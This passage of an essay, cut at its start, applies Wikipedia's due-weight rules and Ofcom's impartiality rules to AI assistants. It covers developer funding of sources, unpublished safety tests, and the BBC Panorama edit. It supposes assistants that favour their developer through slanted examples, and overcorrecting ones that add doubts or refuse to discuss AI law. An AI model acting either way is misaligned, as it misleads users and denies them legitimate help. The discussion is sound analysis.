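| Without the 12 tied to developers | 6 (21%) | 16 (57%) | 6 (21%) |
| Without the 10 tied to rights holders | 18 (60%) | 6 (20%) | 6 (20%) |
| Without either group | 6 (33%) | 6 (33%) | 6 (33%) |
| Each group counted as one source | 7 (35%) | 7 (35%) | 6 (30%) |

The clear majority view becomes "yes" if the assistant excludes only the sources tied to developers, and "no" if it excludes only those tied to rights holders. The share for "no" can be anything from 21% to 60%, depending only on which sources the assistant excludes. Each exclusion sounds reasonable by itself, so a developer could apply the one that suits it and say it relies on independent sources.

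The remedy is to define a financial tie before counting sources, and then apply the definition to every side. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as a professor who had a research grant from an AI company six years ago, or a newspaper that reports on the copyright dispute and owns an archive it hopes to license. Newspapers are among the sources Wikipedia's editors most often treat as reliable, but a publisher is an interested party in that dispute.

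Removing both groups raises the middle position's share from 15% to a third, because it had no interested backers in this example and so kept all six of its sources. The remaining pool is small enough that one more source would shift the shares by several points, so "a third each" is not a precise finding about what disinterested people think.

Excluding developers and rights holders also means that readers will not understand the dispute, because they never hear the arguments of the parties to it. Wikipedia handles this by separating bias from reliability. Johnson and colleagues explain that a government document may be biased and still be a highly reliable source for the government's own position. Similarly, a trade association's paper is good evidence of what its members want but weak evidence of what the law requires. The approach in the last row of the table is one way to apply this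 distinction, since it keeps both parties' arguments in the answer without giving either party more weight for publishing more.

"Independent" therefore has two meanings here. A source is independent of the parties if its author has nothing to gain, and independent of other sources if its author did the work afresh. Twelve articles that repeat one company's press release are not independent of each other, even if twelve disinterested reporters wrote them. This happens often in science news. According to Imperial College London's *BBC science coverage*, three quarters of the BBC's broadcast news items about research covered stories for which the source institution had issued a press release. That doesn't prove the releases prompted the stories, but the BBC Trust thought the proportion high enough to look into.

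### When the developers write the literature

Copyright has two organised sides, but on technical questions about AI, the industry often has no counterpart of similar size. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2023 study of 115,234 papers, which concluded that industry increasingly dominates AI research. It also cites a 2024 study, which found that papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and more often proposed models that set new records.

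An assistant that used citations to measure a view's prominence would partly be measuring how much large technology companies publish and how often they cite each other. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by these companies draw more on one another. University researchers are not a fully separate group either, since the same paper mentions an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry.

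An assistant should weigh the industry's papers according to the claim instead of dropping them, which would lose some of the best work. It can rely on a developer's paper for how a system works, such as how a model handles long documents, because the engineers who built it are likely to know. A Wikipedia editor relies on a government to describe its own policy in much the same way. For a claim about how safe or capable the system is, the assistant should look for tests by people with no stake in the outcome, and give the developer's result less weight until it finds some. It should also count research groups instead of papers, so that a laboratory with 30 publications on a method does not outweigh three universities with one each.

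The same caution applies to critics. A rival company may have paid for a study that finds a fault, and a campaign group may depend on donors who want to hear about dangers. An assistant that checked the funding of favourable research but not of critical research would repeat the mistake in the copyright example.

### Evidence that only the developer has

Under Wikipedia's method, editors can weigh only published material. AI developers hold a lot of evidence that nobody outside has seen, such as internal test results, records of failures and data on how people use their products.

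Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only the seven that went well. An assistant could weigh the published results perfectly and still mislead the user, because the three bad results are missing from the literature. Medicine has long had this problem with drug trials, and researchers now register many trials in advance so that others can see which results never appeared. A developer could also register its tests in advance, or let outside examiners see the full set.

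Until then, the assistant can at least tell users that the published results come from the developer and that the record may be incomplete. It should also be careful about saying "there is no evidence". If only the developer could have collected the evidence, and publishing it would have hurt the developer, users can conclude very little from its absence.

An assistant should not use its developer's unpublished data to rebut a critic until the developer has published it. But if unpublished data supports the critic, the developer should not let the assistant go on telling people that studies have found no problem. A rule of due weight might permit that answer on the basis of published sources, but the developer would know it was misleading, and the duty of accuracy should take priority. The model will usually not have access to the data, so the responsibility falls on the staff who know about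 it.

### When the sources lag behind events

Johnson and colleagues note that neutrality is hard to maintain in an ongoing controversy, when too little time has passed for editors to see how the sources line up. The BBC had a similar difficulty with climate change. Its executives told the Trust in 2008 that the centre ground in climate science had "shifted markedly", but Jones found that some later programmes still presented points the field had settled as scientifically disputed. Weights that were once fair can therefore produce false balance later.

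AI changes much faster than climate science. Suppose eight papers report that AI models fail at a certain task and two report that they succeed. If the eight tested models from 2024 and the two tested current ones, the papers don't contradict each other, because the models improved. An assistant that reported failure as the majority view would be wrong about current models.

An assistant should therefore sort evidence about capabilities by which model the researchers tested before weighing it. The publication date is a poor substitute, since a journal may take a year to print results on a model that the developer has already withdrawn. The reply should also say when the tested models were available, as in "tests of the models available in October found that most could do this". A dated answer remains true after the next release, and the user can tell when to look again. It also shows the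 limits of the assistant's own knowledge, because a model that can't search learns nothing new after its training ends.

Age alone doesn't weaken an argument about values. A 2023 argument for paying authors is as strong three years later, unless the facts behind it have changed. A blanket preference for recent sources would exclude it for no good reason.

A preference for the newest evidence would also favour developers. A company can publish its own test results on the day it releases a model, while outsiders may need weeks or months to run theirs. Until then, the newest evidence comes from the party with the most at stake in the results. The assistant can report the company's figures, but it should add that nobody else has had time to check them yet.

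### Who chooses the sources

Wikipedia's editors choose sources in public. Each citation is on the page, and an editor who thinks an article relies on the wrong sources can say so or add others. Research that Johnson and colleagues review suggests that this works fairly well. Articles tend towards a more moderate tone as they receive more edits, and groups of editors with mixed political views produce better articles.

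An AI developer makes the equivalent choices largely in private. It selects and filters the training data. Text that appears often in that data also tends to influence the model more, so a press release copied by 500 websites may have more influence than one careful study, unless the developer removes the duplicates. If the assistant can search the web, a ranking system selects the few pages it reads before answering. Users may see links to those pages, but not to the ones the system left out.

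An auditor who finds a biased answer needs to know where the bias arose. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish bias in the sources that exist from bias in how editors choose among them, because the remedies differ. The same distinction applies to an assistant in the invented copyright example, where 40% of the full pool of 40 sources favoured a licence. If only 15% of the pages the assistant retrieves favour one, the selection is biased. If the retrieved pages match the pool but the pool contains little except company papers, the bias is in the sources, and a better search engine won't remove it.

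The developer can give up some of this control by using a list of sources that outsiders maintain. English Wikipedia has kept one, the perennial sources list, since 2018. It sorts frequently disputed publications into categories from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Editors debate the ratings in public and archive the discussions. Some ratings depend on the subject or the date. The technology site CNET, for example, is rated generally reliable before October 2020 but generally unreliable from November 2022, after it began publishing AI-generated articles. Editors have also ruled out most uses of Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. An assistant needs a similar precaution, or it may count text from another model, or from itself, as an additional source.

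No list of rated sources will cover everything. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which only 23% of English Wikipedia articles used any source from the perennial list. In another study, researchers could match 16.6% of 29 million citations to an outside rating of political slant and 10.4% to one of reliability. Wikipedia also does not treat its own list as a set of pre-approved or banned publications, because a source can be good for one claim and bad for another. People also dispute the ratings. When editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* suggested that the editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors.

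A developer could also choose the list that gives the most convenient results. To prevent this, it should choose its lists before seeing how they affect the answers, use more than one, and publish any exceptions it makes. It would still need to check separately whether a source has a stake in the subject, because a newspaper's general reliability rating does not show whether the paper is suing an AI company.

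Assistants answer in dozens of languages, which also raises the question of whether one neutrality standard should apply to all of them. Each language edition of Wikipedia runs itself, and only 126 of more than 300 had a formal neutrality policy when Johnson and colleagues counted. Some editions have few reliable sources in their own language. In June 2026, Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* presented a short text that every edition could adopt. Under that text, articles should reflect the range of knowledge in reliable sources, but it does not mention proportion, which the longer English policy treats as essential.

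If an assistant drew only on sources in the user's language, a Welsh speaker and an English speaker in the same street could get different accounts of how much support a British AI bill has. A developer can avoid this by weighing sources from all relevant languages together and translating the result. Local sources should still count for more on local questions, such as how a country's courts have treated AI training.

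## Keeping the developer's opinions out of the answer

An assistant could give every view its due weight and still end by recommending the policy its developer is lobbying for. British broadcasting addresses this with Rule 5.4, which bars providers' own opinions but exempts those about broadcasting itself. An AI developer that adopted the rule would have to decide whether to keep an equivalent exemption, which would cover its opinions about AI.

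### What Rule 5.4 covers

Ofcom's wording is broad. Programmes must leave out "all expressions" of the provider's opinions on matters of controversy or current policy.

The Code's term for the provider is "the person providing the service", which comes from licensing law and can refer to a company. When the commercial broadcaster Capital Radio asked for a definition during the drafting of the Code, Ofcom answered that in this rule the phrase meant the licensee and the person with editorial responsibility. Ofcom's current guidance adds the company's officers and leaves out presenters. A channel's chief executive therefore can't go on the channel to call for a tax cut, but the presenter of a discussion programme can, as long as other views get an adequate hearing.

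Rule 5.4's ban on "all expressions" of opinion is stricter than due impartiality, which is a matter of degree. The rule doesn't contain the word "due", so on its wording a chief executive who calls for a tax cut breaches it even if three opponents reply. According to Ofcom's guidance, calling the opinion personal is not a defence either. An assistant under the same rule would still breach it if it wrote "speaking only for myself" before endorsing its developer's policy.

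Under Ofcom's Code, the ban does not apply when the provider is speaking in a legislature or a court. Parliament's own version of the ban has no such exception. Ofcom's first draft of the Code made an exception only for speeches in a legislature. The exception presumably lets a channel show a House of Lords debate in which one of its directors speaks, or cover a trial in which the company gives evidence.

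Broadcasting rules that bar a broadcaster's own opinions can make an exception for what it says in a legislature or court. An assistant doesn't speak in either place, so it would need the exception only to report what its developer said there. Copying the exception unchanged would be risky, because a developer could put its case to a parliamentary committee and its assistant could then repeat the testimony to millions of people without mentioning anyone who disagreed.

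### How Ofcom works out what a broadcaster thinks

Companies rarely label a statement as their official opinion, so Ofcom often has to infer one. Ofcom explains how it does this most fully in *The Live Desk, GB News, 7 July 2023* (2023). GB News had launched a campaign, "Don't Kill Cash", with a petition asking the government to pass a law protecting cash as a widely accepted means of payment until at least 2050. It promoted the campaign in 28 programmes, including repeats, over five days. One of them, *The Live Desk*, spent almost seven minutes on it and showed viewers where to sign.

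GB News made a defence that an AI developer might well make too. It said the idea came from a staff conversation about older relatives who couldn't pay in cash. It also said that the personal views of the three executives responsible, which they had never made public, had played no part.

Ofcom looked instead at what the company had done. GB News had organised the petition, put its name on the campaign and coordinated the coverage across its schedule. The test in Ofcom's guidance is what the provider's opinions "could reasonably be held to be", so Ofcom did not have to prove what any executive privately believed. It also treated the presenters' arguments as the company's, because they were part of a company campaign.

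GB News also said its position was common sense and needed no opposing view. Ofcom pointed out that, two weeks before the launch, the prime minister had rejected a call for such a law. It added that the standard could not depend on how valuable anyone thought a campaign was to society. Some AI developers sincerely believe their policy proposals would protect humanity, but by this reasoning that belief does not exempt them.

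Ofcom had, by contrast, judged Sky's on-screen support for opposing racism in football to be apolitical. It later noted that this content, unlike the cash campaign, involved no petition for a specific change in the law. By analogy, an assistant may say that people shouldn't use AI to harass others, but not that Parliament should pass the bill its developer supports.

An assistant seems more like the provider than the presenter. A presenter has their own opinions and may disagree with the channel, whereas a model's opinions come from training that the developer controls, and the same model is used in every conversation. If it keeps endorsing a policy that the developer supports, the result looks much more like GB News's coordinated campaign than like one presenter's view.

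Models pick up opinions that nobody at the company chose, and some of these presumably embarrass the developer. But a user can't tell which opinions were deliberate. Ofcom's test of reasonable inference suits assistants because it doesn't depend on intent.

### Where the exception for broadcasting came from

Ofcom traces the ban to the Television Act 1964, which governed the commercial network ITV. The minister responsible, Tony Benn, told the Commons that the ban covered the opinions of both the Independent Television Authority, which ran the network, and the companies that made its programmes (*HC Deb 18 May 1966 vol 728 c250W*, 1966, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates).

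Three years later, an MP asked for the companies' directors to be allowed to speak on programmes that other companies had made. A later minister, John Stonehouse, had already explained that directors could appear if they gave no opinions on political or industrial controversy (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 January 1969 vol 776 c649*, 1969). He refused to go further because he thought impartiality might be in question if directors could use the service "to advocate their own views on matters of public controversy" (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 February 1969 vol 778 c333W*, 1969).

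AI developers are in a similar position because they sell access to their models, and other companies build chatbots on them under other names. A ban that covered only the developer's own app would still let its opinions reach users through those chatbots.

The exception appears in section 6(4) of the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, which required the commission that licensed commercial television to keep out providers' opinions on controversial matters "(other than the provision of programme services)". The 2003 Act exempts opinions "relating to" programme services, which is arguably wider, since an opinion about elections can also relate to programmes.

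The exception may be older than 1990. Ofcom links the ban in its present form, including the exception, to a 1977 report by a committee on the future of broadcasting and a 1981 Act.

The committee's reason for the ban is hard to reconcile with the exception for broadcasting. It thought broadcasters should not use their transmissions "to make propaganda for their own cause", and the cause a broadcaster is most likely to promote is its own industry. It also objected to broadcasters airing views on "general issues of public controversy", and the word "general" perhaps left room for views on broadcasting itself. The Home Office minister David Mellor worried that what he called the "editorialising provisions" of the 1990 Bill might stop a church with a community radio station from broadcasting its own services (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 May 1990 vol 171 c1192*, 1990).

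Parliament probably made the exception for practical reasons. Almost any decision about broadcasting touches on public policy, so without the exception a channel could hardly defend its own programmes on air or explain why it wanted more money. Broadcasters also know the subject well, and viewers can easily tell when a channel is arguing for its own interests.

Ofcom has applied the exception to a campaign at least once. In 2018 Sky News launched "Make debates happen", which called for televised leaders' debates at every general election. Ofcom decided in 2020 that Sky had not broken Rule 5.4, because the campaign expressed Sky's own views on the provision of programme services.

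GB News later complained that Sky could have broadcast debates whenever it liked, and that the real aim was to put pressure on politicians. The complaint had some merit. The campaign asked politicians to change how they fight elections in a way that would have given news channels some very popular programmes, so the exception evidently covers lobbying.

### What the same exception would do for an AI developer

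If the exception were copied word for word, it would let an assistant give its developer's opinions about television. The obvious adaptation is to replace "programme services" with "AI services", but the assistant could then argue for the company's preferred rules on safety testing, copyright, liability and computer chips, since all of these relate to the provision of AI services. Given the Sky decision, the exception would probably cover a petition as well.

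Such a rule would keep the developer's opinions on fox hunting out of the answer but allow its opinions on AI law, where the company has more to gain.

The damage would have some limits, because the broadcasting exception lifts only Rule 5.4 and due impartiality still applies. An assistant with the same exception and the same duty of impartiality would have to give other views a fair hearing alongside its developer's. But it could still take the developer's side every time, as a presenter may, and it would be doing so in millions of private conversations.

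The probable reasons for the exception are also weaker for AI assistants. A viewer who hears a channel ask for more funding recognises its self-interest at once, but somebody asking an assistant about liability law may not know that the developer has a position. Newspapers and rival channels can answer a broadcaster's plea, but they can't answer what an assistant says in a private conversation because they don't hear it.

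Users still need to know an assistant's price and limits, what happens to their data and why it refused a request, and most of these questions have factual answers. If a user asks why the developer thinks a restriction is justified, the assistant can give the reasons and attribute them to the company, so it doesn't need permission to argue for them.

### A rule without the exception

An adapted rule could read:

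1. On any matter of controversy or current policy, and on any other question in which its developer has a stake, the assistant must not express the developer's opinions as its own or as fact.
2. The developer's opinions are those of the company, its officers and the people who decide how the model should behave. They include opinions that a reasonable observer would infer from the company's conduct.
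3. The assistant may report these opinions where they are relevant. It must say whose they are and that this company made the model, and give other significant views due weight.
4. The assistant must not leave out, oppose or belittle an opinion because its developer holds it.

The ban applies to opinions, so the assistant can still state a well-established fact that its developer also states. If independent tests show that a model makes fewer mistakes than the previous one, the assistant may say so even though the developer makes the same claim in its advertisements.

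Rule 5.4 has no equivalent of the permission to report opinions. Read strictly, its ban on "all expressions" might stop a channel from quoting its own chief executive in a balanced report. Applied to AI, the ban would exclude the views of some of the most influential people in the debate.

Whoever applies the rule has to know the developer's opinions. The company could publish a list of its positions, taken from its consultation responses, court filings and executives' speeches, and outsiders could point out anything missing. No list would include opinions the company has never written down, so the rule also covers opinions inferred from its conduct.

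The rule leaves users free to ask for one-sided writing, as long as the assistant would argue the other side just as well.

### Three replies about Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, in December 2026, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules or regulators that end up serving the industry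 they are supposed to control.

Suppose a user asks Claude how governments should regulate the most advanced AI, and consider three invented replies.

The first answer recommends risk assessments, outside testing and a short wait between generations of models, and calls this a sensible middle course between doing nothing and pausing. It doesn't mention Amodei or Anthropic. The second describes several state laws, the case for a pause and the case for relying on existing law, but leaves out Amodei's plan. The third says that Anthropic made the assistant, attributes the plan to Anthropic's chief executive, and reports Sacks's criticism and the case for a pause.

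| Reply | Rule 5.4, with the exception translated to AI | Rule 5.4, without the exception | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the plan | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| Omits the plan | Allowed | Allowed | Breach if the omission is because the plan is Anthropic's |
| Attributes the plan and reports criticism | Allowed | Unclear, because of "all expressions" | Allowed, if each view gets due weight |

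Leaving out Amodei's name makes the first reply worse. A user who saw the name could at least consider the source, but without it the company's programme looks like the assistant's own common sense. Calling the plan a personal proposal would not help, because Amodei is an officer of the company.

The second reply satisfies Rule 5.4 because it contains no opinion of Anthropic's, but it still serves the user badly. It leaves out a detailed law proposed by the head of a leading AI company, and a user who wants to know the options should hear about it. The omission could even help Anthropic by sparing the plan from criticism.

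The third reply complies only if it is written carefully. A careless version would explain five measures in 80 words and then quote two words from Sacks. The user would understand what Amodei wants but learn nothing about the criticism except that it was rude. A better version would explain that large companies can afford assessments and evaluators but smaller competitors may not be able to, so strict rules could protect the firms that asked for them. It would also note that this argument is about who benefits and doesn't settle whether outside testing would catch a dangerous model.

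Users can't avoid the problem by asking a different company's assistant. Axios also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. That support doesn't commit them to the November details, but it means that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, like Claude, come from companies whose leaders have taken a side on slowing AI down. Each of those assistants would have to apply the rule to its own developer.

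### Influence without a stated opinion

Even the adapted rule catches only opinions that someone can point to. In the GB News case, Ofcom could cite the campaign's name, the petition and the words "we at GB News", which the channel's business editor used on air. A developer can influence an answer in ways that leave no such evidence.

Training data is one way a developer's opinions can get into an answer. Suppose a developer's policy papers always present AI regulation as a choice between testing rules and a pause, and the model learns from those papers and from hundreds of articles that repeat them. A user who asks for the main options may then get only those two. The reply would omit liability law and competition law, even though none of its sentences is false or expresses a preference.

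A biased choice of examples is even harder to object to, because each reply is reasonable on its own. Suppose ten well-known proposals would each do when users ask for an example of an AI law. If the assistant names its developer's proposal in six replies out of ten, that proposal becomes the normal example of such a law. The same can happen with accidents if the examples usually come from rival companies.

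Word choice can also favour the developer. An assistant could describe the wait in Amodei's plan as "a short safety check", "a delay to innovation" or "a breathing space for the companies in front". Each emphasises something people dispute. It would be fairer to state how long the wait would last and what the company could not do until it ended, and then report what effect people expect.

Ofcom's broadcasting guidance warns against skewing a programme, for instance by editing people's views in a way that undermines impartiality. In the GB News case, a presenter mentioned the other side's best argument, that cash is expensive for shops to handle. But Ofcom found this too fleeting, and noted that the business editor had talked about the retailers alongside "surveillance capitalism" and "powerful vested interests". An assistant can treat its developer's critics the same way by describing their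 motives and leaving out their reasons.

Broadcasting law also bans techniques that influence viewers without their knowledge, such as the very brief images that the *Broadcasting Act 1990* mentions. A slanted choice of examples can influence readers in a similar way, but the developer may not be aware of the slant either. A ban on deliberate techniques does little to prevent a slant that training introduces by accident.

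A broader duty on the company would cover more of this. Ofcom (2023) described the purpose of Rule 5.4 as stopping broadcasters from using their channels "to advance their own views", and a company can advance a view without expressing it. The draft Code had a separate principle that broadcasters should not use their services "as a platform for their views", but Ofcom replaced it with a general reference to the requirements of the Act. A developer has no statute to follow and could adopt the wider wording as a duty on its staff, alongside the narrower rule for the model.

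The wider duty is difficult to enforce, because a critic can find a slant in the wording or examples of nearly any answer. It makes more sense to judge compliance over many answers than to look for a breach in one. The company can also keep its lobbyists and press officers out of decisions about how the model discusses AI law, and log any request they make. GB News said that its executives had discussed how to cover the cash story without letting their own opinions influence it. A log would give outsiders better evidence than that kind of assurance.

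### Is it worse to hide the developer's views?

Excluding the developer's opinions may make matters worse if it removes only the visible ones. A reader who knows that Anthropic wants a certain law can allow for that when reading Claude's account of it. If Claude leaves out the opinion but its examples are still slanted, the answer looks neutral to the same reader. On this argument, it would be more honest for the assistant to say "Anthropic favours this law, and I was trained by Anthropic" and then make the case for the law. Ofcom gives the argument some support, since it lists the "transparency of its agenda" among the factors that affect whether a programme is duly impartial.

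The objection is strong against a rule that bans every mention of the developer's opinions, but much weaker against the adapted rule, which lets the assistant report those opinions and requires it to disclose its connection to the developer, much as a reporter must declare a personal interest. The reader learns what Anthropic wants, who speaks for it and who disagrees, and the assistant refrains only from saying that Anthropic is right.

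Defenders of open advocacy could reply that reporting an opinion and adopting it are hard to tell apart in practice. An assistant that reports its developer's opinion at length, in the developer's own terms, with a brief objection at the end, has in effect adopted it, even though the wording attributes it to the developer. They would be right, which is why the permission to report depends on due weight. To check for due weight, a reviewer can cover the names in a reply and ask which side seems to have written it.

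Disclosure can turn into advertising. For example, "The company that made me supports strict safety laws" discloses the developer's position but also makes the company sound responsible. If the assistant attached that sentence to every answer about AI, the position would get far more exposure than its standing deserves. The assistant should disclose the position when it bears on the question, and once in a conversation is usually enough.

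A developer also can't assume that readers who know about a bias will correct for it by the right amount. Some will ignore the disclosure, and others will dismiss the whole answer, including the accurate parts. This is a reason to keep the answer itself fair and treat disclosure as an extra protection, rather than rely on disclosure alone as an open advocate does.

### Overcorrecting against the developer

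Training a model not to favour its developer may bias it against the developer. When asked whether its developer's proposal for outside testing of AI models is useful, such a model might add doubts that it would leave out if a university had made the same proposal. It might also describe its developer's minor accident at greater length than a rival's serious one, or refuse to discuss AI law because its developer is involved.

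These answers mislead the user, who asked about testing and got a show of independence from Anthropic, even if that independence can look admirable. They may even serve Anthropic's interests, since an assistant that criticises its developer is good for the developer's reputation.

The broadcasting rules don't require a broadcaster to attack its own opinions. Rule 5.4 stops it from promoting them. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* also required the code on impartiality to make clear that due impartiality doesn't demand "absolute neutrality on every issue". Ofcom told GB News that the channel was still free to cover the use of cash, as long as it followed the Code.

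A reviewer can check for either error by changing the name. If the reviewer attributes Amodei's plan to a senator and the reply becomes warmer, the model is probably overcorrecting. If the reply becomes cooler, the model is probably favouring its developer. The comparison is imperfect because some differences are legitimate. For example, a reply should mention that a company would profit from its own proposal, which may not apply to the senator. But the reply should give the same account of what the plan would do and how good the evidence for it is.

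Employees notice when the assistant is unfair to their employer, and they know whom to tell, but they have much less reason to report an answer that is a little too kind. A developer that corrects whatever its staff complain about will therefore remove the unfair criticism and leave most of the unfair praise. Over many small corrections, this will bias the model in the developer's favour.

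## When the speaker is part of the story

Broadcasters and Wikipedia's editors often have to cover subjects in which one of their own has an interest. They can disclose the interest or give the work to someone else. A developer can easily make its assistant disclose an interest, but has no other speaker to take over when a user asks about the developer.

### Reporters with an interest, and politicians who read the news

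Under Rule 5.8 of Ofcom's Code, a broadcaster must tell the audience about any personal interest of a reporter or presenter that would call the programme's due impartiality into question. A reporter covering a plan to build flats beside their own house would have to say so. The rule doesn't require the broadcaster to take the reporter off the story, though an editor may choose to.

Rule 5.8 applies to people and, as worded, does not cover a company's interest in a story. An assistant owns no house or shares, so a version of the rule for assistants would have to cover the developer's stake instead.

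Rule 5.3, which keeps politicians from reading the news, is stricter because it depends on who the presenter is, however fairly they read the script. Ofcom's *Politicians presenting news* (2025) explains that audiences are likely to see politicians as having "an inherent interest" in promoting a partial view.

Ofcom wrote that document after losing a court case. In March 2024 it had found five GB News programmes in breach of Rules 5.1 and 5.3. GB News challenged two of the decisions, both about shows that Jacob Rees-Mogg presented while he was a Conservative MP. The High Court ruled in February 2025 that a programme can't be both news and current affairs, that Rees-Mogg's was current affairs, and that Rule 5.3 covers only news programmes. Ofcom then withdrew the other three findings as well. According to *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters* (Tobitt,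 2025), Ofcom agreed that the content itself had not been partial.

In May 2025 Ofcom proposed to ban politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. GB News objected that a politician could no longer announce a public figure's death, although party membership has no bearing on such an announcement. The owner of Talk and Times Radio also objected, saying even football scores might count as news.

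Ofcom (2025) dropped the proposal in October and changed its guidance instead. If an MP presents news in another kind of programme, Ofcom will probably treat the MP's status as one factor in judging due impartiality, along with the subject and the MP's position on it. The ban remains for news programmes. Exceptional circumstances can justify breaking it, and Ofcom now defines these as circumstances the broadcaster can't control or foresee. It expects channels that use politicians as presenters to have contingency arrangements. *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news* (Antoniou, 2025) gives the example of a non-political presenter on standby.

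Treating status as one factor suits most questions about an assistant's developer. The company's interest hardly matters if a user asks when it was founded, but it matters a great deal if the user asks whether its latest model is safe. A strict ban would leave the safety question unanswered. The exception wouldn't help, because any developer can foresee that people will ask its assistant about the company, and the developer has no one else ready to answer.

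Ofcom had also asked the research company Ipsos what audiences thought. Nearly all the participants were instinctively against politicians presenting the news, but they disagreed about whether politicians should present current affairs programmes. Some of the safeguards they supported would suit an assistant, such as stating the presenter's party and not letting politicians interview members of their own party. An assistant assessing a statement about safety by its developer's chief executive is much like a politician interviewing a party colleague.

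### How Wikipedia treats editors with a conflict of interest

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline covers people who edit articles about themselves, their family, friends, clients or employers, or anything else they have a close outside tie to. Under the guideline, a conflict describes an editor's situation and doesn't imply bad faith. The guideline strongly discourages these editors from changing the article directly. They should instead propose the change on the article's talk page and let an editor without the tie decide.

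The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use also require paid editors to disclose their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. They can do this on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. So a press officer who wants to correct her company's staff numbers must say who pays her, and she should still ask someone else to make the correction.

Articles about Wikipedia and the Wikimedia Foundation follow the same policies as any other article, but every editor has some attachment to the subject. Wikipedia therefore relies mainly on outside sources for these articles. An article about Wikipedia may cite Wikipedia's own pages as a primary source, but it has to make clear where the material came from and shouldn't overemphasize the project's view of itself.

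An assistant describing its developer is in a similar position, so the sourcing rule is worth copying. But most Wikipedia editors are volunteers who don't work for the Foundation and often criticise it, and any of them can add what a newspaper has reported about the Foundation. Nobody outside an AI company can edit what its assistant says about the company.

### The Panorama edit

A recent dispute at the BBC shows how these safeguards work when the publication is the story. A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast the documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?* It included a clip of Donald Trump's speech on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the US Capitol. The BBC has acknowledged that the film-makers spliced quotations from different sections of the speech to make it seem that Trump was directly urging violence, according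 to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

Simon Carne, in a post on the media law blog Inforrm, compared the clip with the speech. Trump told the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol and make their voices heard there "peacefully and patriotically". More than 50 minutes later, he said "we fight like hell". The programme spliced the lines about walking and fighting together as if Trump had said them in succession, and left out the line about being peaceful. It then showed footage of the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

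*Newsnight*, another BBC programme, had made a similar edit in 2022. A guest who had worked for Trump said on air that the footage was spliced, and the BBC took no public action.

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows what happened inside the BBC. Michael Prescott, a former political journalist and outside adviser to the BBC's standards committee, thought the documentary unbalanced and asked for a review. David Grossman, a former *Newsnight* reporter who carried out such reviews for the committee, reported in January 2025 that the BBC's election coverage was generally excellent, but he raised the problem with the edit. In May the news division rejected the criticism in writing. No viewer had complained, so the standards committee let the matter rest. Samir Shah, who chairs both that committee and the BBC, later said this was wrong.

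Prescott left in June and later sent the BBC's board a memo. It covered much more than *Panorama*, including the Arabic service and an incorrect BBC report that insurers charged ethnic minority customers more because of their ethnicity. He mainly complained that managers corrected individual errors without asking what had caused them. For example, they assured him that everyone at the BBC had read a review of how it covered tax and spending, but none of the staff he asked had. Caroline Daniel, the other outside adviser, disagreed and told MPs that the insurance error had led to new training and new data staff.

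Someone leaked the memo to the *Daily Telegraph*, which published it in early November 2025. The BBC gave no real answer for most of a week while its leaders argued about the apology. News executives wanted to say that a white flash should have marked the cut. Shah and several other board members thought this was inadequate, because the clip and the marching footage had falsely suggested that Trump called for violence. The news division still defended that impression and, according to board member Caroline Thomson, pointed out that Trump had said "fight" 15 times and mentioned peace once.

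Tim Davie, the BBC's director general, and Deborah Turness, its head of news, resigned on 9 November. Shah apologised the next day. Trump sued for $10 billion, and in November 2026 a judge in Florida let the defamation claim proceed without ruling on its merits. The BBC denies that it defamed him.

### BBC News reports on the BBC

Katie Razzall, the BBC's culture and media editor, covered the resignations for the broadcaster in *A seismic moment that shows rift at top of BBC*. She reported that an apology had been ready for days but that the board had stopped Turness from releasing it. She wrote that the BBC had let the story fester, and quoted a former newspaper editor who called the events a coup and another who thought the resignations were right. Two weeks later, the MP chairing the parliamentary hearing read Razzall's words to Shah, the BBC's chair, and asked him whether the delay had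 contributed to Turness's resignation, a question he found hard to answer.

But Razzall worked in the division whose head was in dispute with the board. Her article described the planned apology without giving the board's reason for thinking it inadequate. She did add, in brackets, that other people had told her the news executives were slow to accept the error. The omission doesn't prove loyalty to Turness, since perhaps nobody on the board would explain its position to her. Still, the public didn't hear the board's full argument until MPs asked for it.

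Nick Robinson, presenter of the radio programme *Today*, gave a similar account of the clash, according to The Anglo-Celt's *BBC's Trump crisis exposes fractures at broadcaster*. In *The Spectator*, Joanna Williams accused Robinson of announcing a coup and of sneering at Trump, whose complaint about the edit was correct.

Critics and defenders of the BBC disagreed less about the clip than about what it revealed. Carne argued that the BBC treated a plain misquotation as one more debate about bias, and so spent months discussing a mistake it should simply have corrected. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* (2025) defended the corporation, arguing that the edit was wrong but not clearly misleading, because a congressional committee had concluded that Trump did incite the attack. It also rejected Prescott's suggestion that the BBC should have made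 an equally aggressive film about Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.

Carne has the better argument about the clip. Trump may have incited the attack by other means, but viewers wrongly thought they were hearing a continuous passage of his speech. Prospect is more persuasive about the standards committee. By its count, two of the five members were Davie and Turness, who were responsible for the journalism the committee reviewed.

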